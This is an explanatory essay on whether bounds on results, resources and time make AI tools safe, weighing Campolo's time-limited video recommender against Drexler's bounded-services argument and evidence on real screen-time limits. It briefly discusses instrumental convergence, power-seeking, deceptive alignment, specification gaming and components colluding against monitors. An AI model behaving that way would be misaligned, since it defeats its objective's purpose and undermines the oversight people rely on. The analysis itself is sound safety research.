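# Whether limits on optimisation make AI tools safe

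## The claim and the terms it uses

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can harm people and how to prevent it. Much of the worry in the field is about a hypothetical system that can do most intellectual work, acts on its own and pursues its goals without limit. A natural response is to build more limited systems. Some researchers propose systems that work on a bounded task with a fixed amount of time and money. Others propose tools, which compute an answer and leave a person to act on it. Map applications and translation programs already work in roughly this way, and few people worry about them.

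In *Thinking of tool AIs* (2019), a short post on the online forum LessWrong, Michele Campolo makes two claims. The first is that strong constraints on optimisation (a system's search for the options that score best) do not ensure safety. The second is that people are wrong to think of tools as naturally safe. Campolo concludes that safety would remain a problem even if artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work that people do, turned out to be impossible. Campolo's main example is a video recommender with a cap on viewing time. The idea of the cap comes from a phrase of Eric Drexler's, whose report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), pictures advanced AI as a range of bounded services.

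*Tool AI*, LessWrong's index page for the subject, dates the post to 20 November 2019, three years before chatbots became widely used. Campolo's examples are recommenders, maps and game-playing programs.

### The vocabulary

One small example illustrates most of the terms. Suppose a clinic has a program that schedules the next day's appointments and is built to fit in as many patients as possible. The number of patients is the program's objective, which is the quantity it is designed to maximise. The clinic wants healthier patients, but nobody can measure that overnight, so the number of patients stands in for health. A measurable objective that stands in for what people want is called a proxy. The program compares possible timetables and keeps the one that fits in the most patients. Searching in this way for the options that score highest on an objective is called optimisation.

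The clinic also has a rule that no doctor works more than eight hours. This is a constraint, a condition the system must meet even if breaking it would better serve the objective. The program may run for only one minute each evening. This is a resource limit, a constraint on the time, computing power, money, data or actions a system may use. Patients with complicated illnesses now wait longer, because one long appointment takes as much time as several short ones. Their longer wait is a side effect, a consequence of the system's operation that its objective doesn't count.

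*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with advisers from over 30 countries, uses the term goal misspecification for the gap between the count and the patients' health. It describes the objective in such cases as an "imperfect proxy" for what the developer intended.

A tool computes and presents results and leaves the action to a person, as when a program proposes a timetable and a receptionist makes the bookings. An agent chooses and carries out actions in pursuit of a goal, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it picks its own path. Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made this distinction in May 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute, an organisation that worked on AI risk. LessWrong reprints the passage as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. On his account, both kinds of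 program first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what A is, what it would probably lead to and which other actions score well, whereas an agent executes A. Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, uses "tool" in much the same sense, for AIs that classify or predict while people approve and execute every action.

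A tool differs from an agent only in the second step. In the first step, a tool can search just as hard as an agent, and its builders can choose P just as badly. Karnofsky argued that because no part of a tool's instructions tells it to maximise a parameter, there is no reason to expect deliberate trickery from it. That may well be right, but it doesn't address the clinic case, which involved no trickery.

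A service, in Drexler's sense, is a task that someone performs for a client, typically with "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". An everyday example is a translation program that turns one letter into French and then stops. Bengio and colleagues, in the international report, still class AGI as hypothetical and define it as AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. The nearest familiar comparison is a capable office worker who can learn the accounts this year and contract law the next.

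### Three properties that often travel together

People who expect modest systems to be safe tend to have in mind a system that is not general, is not an agent, and is bounded. A system can have any one of these properties without the other two.

An owner might leave a trading program buying and selling with no end date and no cap on its stake. The program is not general, because it only trades. It is an agent, because it acts without asking anyone, and it has no meaningful bounds.

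The best example of a system that is general and unbounded but not an agent is still a proposal, the "Scientist AI" described by Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It takes any question with a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. The paper divides agency into intelligence, the ability to act in the world, and goal-directedness. The proposed design keeps the first, reduces the second and aims to remove the third. Bengio and colleagues expect the system to become safer with more computing power, because its training has a single correct solution and more computing brings it closer to that solution.

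The remaining case is a system that is bounded but neither narrow nor passive. One example is a coding assistant that runs on a general-purpose model, edits files by itself and must stop after an hour or after spending ten dollars. It is an agent, and it can do many other tasks. It falls short of AGI, but "general" here only has to mean "not built for one task". The human equivalent is a builder hired for a day with a fixed budget.

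Writers on the subject often conflate these properties. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as bounded and contrasts it with "agentic AGI" that carries out open-ended goals over unbounded time, so all three properties change at once. *Bounded AI might be viable*, a forum post, treats AGI as corresponding to "unbounded, non-interruptible optimization", though a general system could have a deadline and an off switch. The Scientist AI paper, by Bengio and colleagues, is more careful. It lists narrowing a system's knowledge, reducing the scope of its actions and shortening its planning horizon as separate measures, each of which acts on a different part of the danger.

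According to LessWrong's index page, "tool AI" generally refers to an AGI with very broad abilities that only gives answers. Campolo applies the term to software already in use. Someone who defends a question-answering AGI could therefore accept everything Campolo says about recommenders without changing their position. Likewise, proof that a general system can safely answer questions would not show that a narrow one with a bad objective does no damage.

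### The argument in steps

Campolo argues mostly through the recommender, but the reasoning behind it is general, and it comes to this:

1. A system can meet every limit on it and still optimise a poor proxy.
2. The limits need not touch what the proxy omits.
3. So harm to what the proxy omits can remain while every limit holds.
4. Nothing in steps 1 to 3 requires the system to be general or to be an agent.

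Step 3 gives the claim about constraints. Steps 3 and 4 together give the claim about tools and the conclusion that avoiding AGI would not solve the problem of AI safety.

To check the first two steps with numbers, suppose the clinic has one doctor who works an eight-hour day, or 480 minutes. A routine visit takes 10 minutes and a complicated one takes 40. If at least 48 routine patients are waiting, the highest possible count is 48, which the program reaches by booking only routine patients. Each complicated patient would take the place of four routine ones and lower the count by three. The program has obeyed the eight-hour rule and its one-minute limit, but no complicated patient has an appointment.

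If the working day is cut to six hours, the best timetable has 36 routine patients and still no complicated ones. Cutting the computing time from a minute to a second changes nothing, because finding the best timetable only takes sorting the patients by length of visit. These limits are real and the program meets them, but they restrict working hours and computing, and the harm comes from something else.

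A different kind of rule would help, such as one that reserves 80 minutes of the clinic's day for complicated cases. The program would then book two of those cases and 40 routine patients. The total of 42 is six fewer than before, but the neglected patients get in. This constraint works because it covers what the proxy left out, so somebody had to notice the omission first.

As for step 4, the clinic's program has information only about appointments and books nobody by itself. The receptionist who approves its timetable sees a full and lawful day because the timetable doesn't show the missing patients. Campolo observes that a recommender that takes up most of its users' day would likewise not oppose its own shutdown, start acquiring resources or build a model of itself in order to improve itself. Both systems cause harm without any of the behaviours that people fear from AGI.

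The steps seem sound, but they are weaker than they may first appear. Steps 1 to 3 are worded with "can" and "need not", so they establish that a limited system may do harm, but not how often or how severely. A reader could accept the logic and still think that most proxies are decent or that most omissions are trivial. Only evidence about actual systems could change that reader's mind.

### What the claim leaves standing

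The claim that limits do not ensure safety means only that they are not sufficient. Campolo plainly thinks they are useful, since the post credits the cap on viewing time with preventing the worst outcomes, and Campolo lists constrained optimisation among the things a safe tool needs. At the clinic, a manager who allowed the program to plan only Mondays would cut the damage by about four fifths over a five-day week, even though this crude limit takes no account of complicated illnesses. To contradict Campolo, an opponent would have to show that a limit is enough to ensure safety, not just that it reduces harm.

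Campolo claims that, "if our standards of safety are set high enough", bounds on results, resources and time fail to "guarantee positive outcomes". Both "guarantee" and "positive" make this a demanding standard. People in this debate use at least three standards of safety, and how well the claim holds up depends on which one is used.

The strictest meaning of "safe" is "causes no harm". Campolo's criteria use this meaning, since they describe a technology that causes no problems of any sort. By that standard, the claim about constraints is true but fairly trivial. Campolo concedes in a footnote that all software can have negative side effects, and treats even the best examples as only approximately free of them. If no software meets the standard, resource limits are not unusual in failing to make a system meet it.

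Engineers and regulators mostly work with a standard of acceptable harm. In the international report, Bengio and colleagues define a safe system as one "unlikely to cause harm", and a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. A risk threshold is the level above which risk is no longer acceptable. They also define marginal risk as how much releasing a system adds to existing risk. This suggests that the question for the clinic is whether complicated patients wait longer than they did when the receptionist planned the day by hand. Under this standard, Campolo's claim is neither trivial nor obviously true, because it depends on how large the side effects are and what people will tolerate in exchange for the benefits.

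The report's definition covers harm through malicious misuse or malfunction. The clinic's program is doing exactly what its builders told it to do, so it would count as safe if the definition is read narrowly. But the entry on goal misspecification classes a badly chosen objective as a failure in its own right, and that reading is closer to what most people would want the word "safe" to cover.

The most lenient standard is that a system causes no catastrophe. In the Scientist AI paper, Bengio and colleagues use "catastrophic" for risks of very high severity, up to human extinction, and argue that society should not run experiments that might end that way, even when nobody can say how likely the outcome is. The clinic's program easily meets this standard, and as far as anyone can tell, most narrow software with a mediocre objective would too. A system that fails the strictest standard may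 still meet the other two, so an example of ordinary harm does not show that limits fail to prevent catastrophe. To show that, one would also have to argue that the proxy omits something people cannot do without, and that nobody would notice and step in while the loss was still reversible. Campolo does not argue for either premise. When a commenter objected that the law would intervene long before a video site took up everyone's day, Campolo replied that the scenario was there to make readers think about the word "tool", and that the message was never that catastrophes are easy to bring about.

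## The case that bounded tasks are safer

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) replies to a particular account of how AI could cause a catastrophe. Around 1990 Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, remarked in conversation that a system with the narrow goal of playing the best possible game of chess could pursue it by turning every resource within reach into chess-playing machinery. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised the point in 2014. He argued that an agent can usually better achieve its final goal, whatever it is, by staying in operation, keeping the goal unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving its technology and acquiring resources. He called this instrumental convergence, and it explains how a system with a harmless-sounding goal might end up competing with people for the resources they need to live.

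Drexler accepts this reasoning for agents whose goals reach indefinitely into the future, but argues that most useful AI has no such goals. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and more intelligence would not widen that goal. Acquiring another data centre would only delay the translation. The phrase that Campolo picked up comes from a summary of this argument on page 32, where Drexler says that services are typically bounded in results, resources and time, and immediately adds that pursuing Bostrom's subgoals would make such a service perform worse. The phrase therefore helps to explain why a translation program would not try to take over the world, but Drexler did not offer it there as a test of whether a service does any harm.

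### How optimisation can narrow a system

Drexler argues that for bounded tasks, optimising a system harder can make it less dangerous, contrary to what many people assume. He is mostly writing about optimisation in which developers search among possible designs for a system and keep the one that scores best. The clinic's program also optimises, but it searches among timetables. Strong optimisation by developers can produce a system that does hardly any searching of its own. The fuller argument is in section 8 of the report.

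Optimisation of this sort removes abilities that use resources without helping with the task. Drexler's examples are a race car, which has no room for many passengers, and a bus, which is too slow to set speed records. These limits come from what the engineers are optimising for, not from a rule. Extra seats add weight, so engineers who want speed take them out. In the same way, a translation system that could also plan driving routes would use memory and computing power for an ability that never improves a translation. If developers count that resource use when they score designs, a design without route planning will score higher.

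Distant effects fall outside the objective for a different reason. A translation system is scored on the quality of one text, and nothing that happens next year or in another country adds to the score. Developers who select for that score are therefore not selecting for systems that change the wider world. Drexler describes remote effects as "unintended, not actively optimized", so they may still occur. The score doesn't reward a system for avoiding them.

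The last part of the argument concerns a familiar worry, that a powerful system with a badly worded goal will find a plan that meets the goal in an unexpected way and has terrible side effects. To find such a plan, the system has to model much of the world outside its task and compare long chains of actions. If developers penalise the use of computing, designs that do all this lose to designs that don't. Developers can set the penalty higher than the actual cost of electricity to keep a system small. They can also withhold information, because a component cannot use or pass on what it never received.

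This defence has an advantage over the rule that reserved 80 minutes for the clinic's complicated cases. Somebody had to notice those patients before writing the rule, whereas a penalty on computing discourages elaborate plans that nobody has foreseen. But it does nothing about harm that takes no planning. The clinic's program made its timetable by sorting patients by length of visit, which takes very little computing. A high penalty would, if anything, favour that timetable over a more carefully planned one.

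The penalty also leaves in place any ability that improves performance enough to outweigh it. Drexler wants translation systems to know history, chemistry and human motives because this improves their translations, and he argues that such broad knowledge is harmless when it serves a narrow task. That seems right for translation, but a system that negotiates contracts has to predict how people will react and plan several moves ahead, so optimisation would strengthen the abilities that a harmful plan requires. Drexler calls it an open question how many tasks resemble translation in this respect.

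### The condition missing from the short phrase

Drexler attaches conditions to all of this. The objective must be bounded in space, time and scope, and the score must assign costs both to resource use and to off-task effects, meaning consequences that lie outside the task. He states the conditions in words, but a simple formula makes it easier to see what each one does:

score = V − aR − bE

Here V is the value of the completed task, R is the amount of resources used, E is the amount of unwanted off-task effects, and a and b are the penalties per unit of R and E. Bounding the task limits what counts towards V, so distant effects add nothing to it. A positive a strips out unused abilities and penalises elaborate planning. Side effects count against an option in the developers' search, or the system's own, only if b is positive. Stronger optimisation should then reduce unwanted effects. If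 b is zero, Drexler's argument supports only the weaker claim that the system is not aiming at them.

In the clinic example, the result depends on the size of b. Suppose five complicated patients are waiting, along with many routine ones, and the program loses b points for each complicated patient it leaves out. If b is 2, a day of 48 routine patients scores 48 − 10 = 38. Booking all five complicated patients takes 200 minutes and leaves room for 28 routine ones, for a score of 33, so the program still leaves the complicated patients out. If b is 4, the routine day scores only 28, the mixed day still scores 33, and all five get appointments. Each complicated patient booked lowers the total number of patients seen by three, so when b is below 3 the highest-scoring schedule leaves them out, and better searching doesn't change that.

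Nothing in the phrase on page 32 corresponds to b. Even "bounded resources" is weaker than a penalty on resource use, since a program with a limit of one minute can use the whole minute without penalty. In *Thinking of tool AIs*, Campolo cites only that page, and argues that a recommender could satisfy all three bounds and still have bad side effects. This is a sound objection to the phrase but not to the argument of section 8, because a recommender with no penalty for its side effects doesn't meet Drexler's conditions. Campolo's own proposal, that an ideal safe tool has no negative side effects, is similar to the condition that the phrase left out, but stricter.

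In Campolo's defence, Drexler often uses the shorter version himself. In a 2018 talk with the same title as his report, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes AI services as doing roughly what someone wants "in bounded time with bounded resources". This makes it easier to understand why someone would take the bounds to be the whole case for safety.

Drexler's report also describes the full set of conditions as natural for AI services, which seems too optimistic. It is natural to limit resource costs, because somebody pays for the computers and wants the answer soon. Side effects, however, mostly fall on other people. A clinic that earns a fee per visit loses nothing when complicated patients wait, so it has little financial reason to include that wait in the program's score. Economists call such costs externalities, and businesses often leave them out until a law or a scandal forces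 a change. The condition on side effects is therefore the least likely to arise by itself, although it matters most for everyday harm.

### Who could set the price of side effects

Drexler's main answer is a model that predicts human approval. Developers would train it on news, history, fiction, court records, advice columns and other accounts of what people did and what others thought of it. They could add difficult cases by inviting the public to try to fool the model. Given a description of an action or event, the model would predict how people would judge it, and developers could use the predictions to set constraints and penalties for other systems. If the model predicted that people would care about an effect but could not predict whether they would approve, those systems could ask someone.

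In the talk, Drexler stresses that a model of this kind is not an agent. A planning system would submit a possible outcome, and the model would predict whether people would mostly welcome it, mostly object or disagree among themselves. He recalls Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, remarking that the usual disaster stories assume superintelligence without common sense. Drexler also expects companies to build models of human concerns whatever happens in safety research, if only to sell products or sway voters.

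By 2023 Drexler thought this prediction had come true. Large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, had learned enough about human opinion to identify plans that nobody would accept, such as turning the world into paperclips. He granted that such a model would help only if AI systems consulted it.

As Drexler points out in the report, the approach is limited because predicting whether people will approve of an event is a different task from predicting the event. An approval model can therefore reject a perverse plan that states its intended results, and still miss a consequence that nobody foresaw. That makes it much better suited to catching catastrophic schemes than slow, unplanned harm. Almost any reader of human writing could tell that people would object to a program seizing a power station. But the clinic's timetable describes a full and lawful day, so an approval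 model that saw only the timetable would probably pass it, as the receptionist did.

Drexler thinks that the criteria for approval may be fairly straightforward for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs, where people want different things. Somebody then has to choose whose approval counts, and the system's owner will usually make that choice. When an audience member at the talk asked whether Facebook and Google could be trusted to align their AI with human values, Drexler replied that he worried more about whether the organisations themselves were aligned with general goals.

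### What Drexler concedes

Drexler titles section 14 of the report "The AI-services model brings ample risks", and elsewhere he denies that any particular control measure must be sufficient. Some of the risks come from misuse, since a criminal or a hostile government can use AI services as readily as anyone else, although defenders can use them too. A developer could also use bounded services to build an unbounded agent, the kind of agent that those services were supposed to make unnecessary.

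Other risks arise when everyone involved is willing. Drexler notes that developers were already using AI to make games more addictive, to build comfortable filter bubbles (streams of material that mostly match what a person already likes or believes) and to tune messages for appeal whether or not they were true. He expects "enormous scope" for advanced systems to please the people they harm. One of his examples is XiaoIce, a chatbot trained partly to make conversations as long as possible. Each reply from such a chatbot is a small, bounded task, but together the replies can take up a great deal of someone's life. Campolo's objection also rests on filter bubbles as a side effect. Drexler had listed them as a danger of AI services ten months before Campolo's post, so the two agree about this kind of harm.

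Drexler most weakens the case against catastrophe when he concedes that linked services could develop agent-like behaviour that no one intended, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. For example, one service might propose a plan, another carry it out, and a third measure the result and ask the first for a better plan. Even if every call finishes on time and within budget, those limits don't apply to the loop as a whole, which has no end date and keeps optimising for whatever the third service measures.

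Drexler replies that developers can use fixed components that do not learn while they run, give them different information and competing roles, and record which arrangements misbehave. He expects odd interactions to be routine, so developers should learn from them what to avoid before anything very powerful exists. This is plausible for failures that appear early and do little damage. But he says that adaptive agents deliberately built with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, present particularly difficult problems.

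### The position after language models

Large language models have since weakened the comparison with the race car and the bus. Drexler's report came out in 2019, a month before the first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model from OpenAI. In it he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but a single language model can translate a letter and then plan a journey. Drexler acknowledged in 2023 that he had imagined specialised systems for specialised services, and that general agents now looked easier to build than he had thought.

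Drexler still held that the overall picture fitted. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and he pointed to research in which much smaller models, made for one task, outperformed large general ones. That shows developers can leave out abilities a task doesn't need. But a general model instructed to do a narrow job, such as translation, keeps its other abilities, and different instructions may bring them out. Drexler himself observed that language models could play the part of a system with modest goals or propose plans for world conquest, depending on the prompt.

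He also qualified the argument about resources. Developers try to make models smaller and cheaper to run, as the argument predicts. But pricing each task does not limit how many tasks are run, and more capable models attract more users, who run more copies. Total resource use and total impact on the world therefore go up, along with unintended consequences.

Drexler's later writing focuses less on stripping systems down and more on how people organise them. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, an essay that draws together two years of articles, he compares AI to a large institution working on a difficult project. Several models propose competing plans, and others criticise them. People choose a plan with AI advice, and specialised systems carry out bounded pieces of it with fixed authority and budgets. Other systems check the results so that people can revise the plan. No component needs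 an open-ended goal, and none has to be fully trustworthy, because critics and monitors with opposing roles make collusion difficult. Clark (2026), in the AI newsletter *Import AI 441*, introduced Drexler's thinking as a shift from single systems to an ecology, with institutions to direct it.

The essay grants that a system which persistently pursued an unbounded goal would tend to acquire resources and protect itself. Drexler claims that these conditions are "contingent on design choices and task structures", and so do not come automatically with high intelligence. Evolution gave animals a drive to survive because those without it left no descendants, whereas developers select models for task performance, and a model's own survival is not part of the training objective. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to his work, calls this rejection of anthropomorphism a cornerstone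 of his perspective.

The evolutionary contrast shows that a drive to survive is not inevitable, but training may still produce one, since models learn from text by people who have that drive and some tasks reward persistence. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* lists remaining risks, including deceptive alignment (a system only appearing to share its developers' aims), human misuse and specification gaming (a system meeting the letter of its objective but defeating its purpose). Drexler classes these as problems of engineering and governance. If he is right, power-seeking AI is avoidable, but avoiding it depends on developers continuing to choose bounded designs even if, as Gwern argues, agents outperform tools.

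## A video recommender with a time limit

Campolo based the capped recommender in *Thinking of tool AIs* on YouTube's, which ranks videos for each viewer. Outsiders don't know its full objective, which changes often, but Campolo assumes it gives heavy weight to the time a person is likely to spend on each video. Campolo then imagines that people have less willpower than they do now, and that faster hardware lets the recommender compare more videos before ranking them. In that world people might spend almost the whole day on the site.

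Campolo's remedy is to make the recommender suggest videos at random once a session passes a set length. Presumably most people then lose interest and leave. The objective stays the same, so until then the recommender ranks videos exactly as it would without the limit. It still suggests videos that resemble the ones a person has already watched, and the person still ends up in a filter bubble, though for fewer hours.

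### The numbers

Suppose a user watches videos about topic A for 6 minutes each, on average, and videos about topic B for 5.5 minutes. The user evidently likes both. But a recommender that ranks each video by expected viewing time puts every A video above every B video, however small the gap. With a 60-minute threshold, it shows ten A videos and no B videos. If the company halves the threshold, it shows five A videos and still no B videos.

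| Rule | Videos shown before the threshold | Share about topic A | Time they take |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60-minute threshold | 10 A | 100% | 60 minutes |
| 30-minute threshold | 5 A | 100% | 30 minutes |
| 6-minute threshold | 1 A | 100% | 6 minutes |
| 60-minute threshold, no topic twice in a row | 5 A and 5 B | 50% | 57.5 minutes |

In the first three rows, the threshold changes how much the user watches but not the choice of topic. The rule in the last row changes the choice of topic, and the company loses only 2.5 minutes of viewing over ten videos.

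Campolo discusses very low thresholds in a footnote. They solve the filter bubble problem but make the recommender useless, because it suggests random videos most of the time. With a 6-minute threshold, someone who stays for an hour gets one video chosen for them and 54 minutes of random ones, many perhaps in languages they don't speak.

At ordinary thresholds, the limit probably reduces the problem by more than the slight amount claimed in the footnote. If the harm of one-sided viewing is proportional to the time watched, cutting viewing from an hour to half an hour halves the harm, and the user may spend the freed time on something unrelated to topic A. The limit doesn't reduce the harm from the remaining half hour.

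The table also assumes that the recommender scores videos one at a time. Suppose instead that it planned whole sessions to maximise the total minutes watched before the threshold. If the user was going to stay for the full hour, ten A videos would fill it and so would eleven B videos, with the last one cut slightly short. Both sessions would score the same. So a limit can sometimes remove the incentive to narrow what people see, a possibility Campolo doesn't consider. But it creates no incentive to offer variety, and if B videos made the user even slightly more likely to leave early, the recommender would favour A again.

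### What one counterexample can prove

The time-limited recommender seems to be a bounded system that does harm, and one such system is enough to refute the idea that bounds on results, resources and time make a system safe. This assumes that recommenders narrow what people watch, although Hosseinmardi (2024) points out in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* that studies disagree about how much of the narrowing comes from users' own preferences. If real recommenders turned out not to narrow what people watch, the one in the table would still be a possible system that obeys its limit and shows a single topic. It would still refute the idea, but that would matter much less in practice.

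The rule against repeating a topic is also a constraint, and it fixes this particular harm, so the example doesn't show that every constraint would fail. A penalty of more than half a minute of score for repeating a topic would also work, because B would then outrank A after every A video. Neither measure would help if the videos on both topics were false or cruel.

A defender of Drexler could reply that the recommender never had bounded results. Each session ends on time, but the recommender uses what it learns from one session to choose videos for the next. Over a year, this could change what a person knows and believes. If "results" includes such lasting effects, the recommender fails Drexler's criterion and so is not a counterexample to it.

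This reply is reasonable, but it makes the criterion much harder to apply. An engineer can easily check that a session ended after an hour. To check that the recommender's effects on people were bounded, the engineer would have to study those people for months and know which effects to look for. On this reading, "bounded results" comes close to meaning "no serious side effects", which is what Campolo wanted to add.

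### Whether governments would step in first

The commenter who objected to Campolo's scenario expected YouTube to become illegal if people spent almost all day on it, "and then everything would be fine". Campolo conceded this, admitted that different wording might have been better and promised to think more often about feedback that doesn't come from the technology.

Companies can provide some of that feedback themselves. The post quotes Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, as saying that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. If his account of his own employer is accurate, public criticism led the company to change its objective, which goes further than a time limit.

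Governments have also acted on levels of use far below those in Campolo's scenario. In December 2025 Australia banned social media for children under 16. Given's *More than 80% of kids still using social media despite ban* describes the first official evaluation, in which the country's online safety regulator surveyed 803 children aged 10 to 15 and their parents. The share of children using at least one restricted platform fell from 85.9% just before the ban to 81.5% three months into it. The share with accounts fell more, from roughly 52% to 42%. More than half of the children said that the platforms had never asked them to confirm their age, and 37% had entered an age of 16 or over.

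These are early results, and the government plans to double the maximum fine for companies that don't comply. Reuters' *Australia defends teen social media ban after study shows most still online* reports that Andrew Leigh, an assistant minister, argued that nobody expects full compliance with minimum drinking ages either. That is a fair defence of having the law, but it doesn't support the second half of the commenter's prediction, that everything would be fine once a ban was in place.

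The US state of Virginia tried a limit closer to Campolo's. From January 2026 its law required social media companies to limit users under 16 to one hour a day. The limit applied to each service separately, so a teenager with three apps could have spent three hours, and parents could raise or lower it, according to a judge's *Memorandum Opinion* (2026). In February the judge blocked the law because it violated the constitutional protection of free speech, according to Bloomberg Law's *Social Media Age Verification Law in Virginia Barred by Court* (2026). Virginia appealed in March, according to NetChoice, the trade association that brought the case, whose members include YouTube and Facebook.

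The commenter is probably still right about the catastrophe. Australia and Virginia had to separate children from adults, which is difficult online. A site that consumed everyone's day would be far more visible, and a government could shut it down for everybody without checking anyone's age. With the time-limited recommender, by contrast, people who watch an hour of similar videos each day still go to work and sleep at night. They may not notice that anything is missing, so the harm could continue for years without anyone proposing a ban.

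### Limits that people can dismiss

Campolo's threshold restricts the recommender, so the user cannot turn the threshold off, although they could search for A videos or open another app. Many real limits are weaker, and most of the evidence about them is on whether they reduce viewing at all, which Campolo assumes.

TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for users under 18 in March 2023. When the hour is up, the app asks for a passcode, and teenagers who enter it can keep watching, according to a CNN report published by KEYT. One of the reporters who first covered TikTok's internal documents on the feature told Louisville Public Media (2024) that it consists of prompts that TikTok publicly calls a limit.

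Those documents came out through a lawsuit that Kentucky filed in October 2024. State officials had blacked out parts of the complaint so poorly that Kentucky Public Radio could copy and paste the hidden text. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) reports that when TikTok tested the prompts, teenagers' average use fell from 108.5 minutes a day to about 107. If nobody had been able to pass 60 minutes, the average would have fallen by at least 48.5 minutes, so the prompts achieved about 3% of that reduction.

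Kentucky alleges that TikTok never wanted a large reduction. ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform* lists some of the evidence. TikTok judged the feature partly by whether press coverage of it improved public trust, and planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use dropped by more than 10%, or about 11 minutes a day. An executive approved it only on condition that it had minimal impact on the company's main business measures. If these allegations are accurate, TikTok chose a limit that would barely affect the quantity it was trying to maximise. A company that profits from viewing time can easily do this when it also designs the limit.

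Kentucky's lawyers chose these extracts to support their case. TikTok replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes old documents out of context. The company also said it had introduced the time limits voluntarily. Neither Allyn and colleagues nor ABC News gives the number of teenagers in the test or its length, so it is hard to judge how precise the 1.5-minute figure is.

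Another of the documents is more relevant to Campolo's argument. Allyn and colleagues report that it describes TikTok users as being "placed into 'filter bubbles' after 30 minutes of use in one sitting". One employee who followed several accounts devoted to sadness and pain wrote that it took 20 minutes to reach a "negative" bubble. If those figures are right, even a 60-minute limit that nobody could dismiss would leave enough time for a filter bubble to form. But the 20-minute figure comes from one employee's test, and the basis for the 30-minute figure is unclear.

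The European Commission has reached a similar view of the prompts. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) describes TikTok's time management tools as "easy to dismiss". The Commission wants TikTok to introduce effective breaks, including at night, to end endless scrolling after a certain time, and to adapt the recommender. It evidently doubts that better breaks would be enough while the ranking stays the same. Its concern is compulsive use, though, so this doesn't confirm Campolo's worry about filter bubbles. The findings are provisional, and TikTok has called them "categorically false", according to Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge "categorically false" DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

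Reminders can also increase use. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a week-long randomised trial that one of China's largest short-video apps ran in 2022. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the app gave these videos a higher score between 1 and 5 a.m., until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. During the campaign, the first group used the app 14.75% more at night and 2.18% more overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, its night use was still 3.6% higher.

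Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from people's responses. Some users liked celebrity videos more than it had estimated, so it began to show them more celebrity entertainment, games, anime and sport. The shares of news and books fell. These shifts were small, mostly under 4% of each category's usual share, but they continued after the campaign ended, which suggests the recommender had changed its ranking. The trial did not include a plain reminder without a celebrity, so it cannot show whether one would also have got people to go to bed.

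The same thing could happen with Campolo's threshold. Random videos after the first hour would give the recommender data on topics it had never tested. Suppose the user discovers an interest in topic C and watches a random video about it for 7 minutes. If the recommender keeps learning, C now outranks both A and B, and the next day's hour may again consist of a single topic.

### Limits that people can evade

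China's rules on gaming go further than a prompt, because they make companies enforce time limits for minors. From November 2019, online game companies had to restrict players under 18 to 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on public holidays, and lock them out from 10 p.m. to 8 a.m.

In *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2023), Zendle, Flick and colleagues looked for an effect in records from Unity Technologies, whose software many developers use to build games. The records covered 7.04 billion hours of play and about 2.4 billion player profiles in China, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after it. The researchers counted play as heavy if a profile was active for more than 4 hours a day on 6 days of the week. The average share of profiles with heavy play in a given week was 0.77% before the rule and 0.88% after it.

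That increase doesn't mean the rule backfired. Zendle and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat only a doubling of the odds as meaningful, and the odds rose by 14%. They rose more in Belgium and Sweden, among other countries, over the same weeks. The researchers also followed 10,000 profiles throughout the period and found no reduction in heavy play. They then checked the stricter rule of September 2021, which allowed minors one hour on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. Heavy play rose again, from 0.44% to 0.59%.

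The main weakness of the study is that the records contain no ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in Unity's records, then even if every minor in China had stopped playing these games in November 2019, average play per profile would have fallen by only about 0.1 hours a week, from 1.64 to 1.54. It rose by 0.12 hours, but a modest increase in adults' play could have hidden the effect of all minors stopping. Tencent's figure dates from after the first rule, and minors may have had a larger share before it. Even so, Zendle and colleagues seem too confident when they call an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation.

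They do identify two ways in which minors could have avoided the rule. Some may have borrowed an adult's account. Others may have moved from large companies, which can afford to check ages, to the small developers who make most of the games in Unity's records. In the second case, the rule could have worked at Tencent but failed in the games the study covered.

In *The impact of the world's first regulatory, multi-setting intervention on sedentary behaviour*, Li, Valerino-Perea and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of age by asking pupils directly. They compared answers from 7,054 children and teenagers in Guangxi province in autumn 2020 with the same pupils' answers a year later, just after the stricter rules began. Total screen time fell by 6.4%, or about 10 minutes a day. Time on phones, tablets and handheld consoles, which the researchers considered the best available measure of online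 gaming, fell by 3.7%, but the margin of error included no change.

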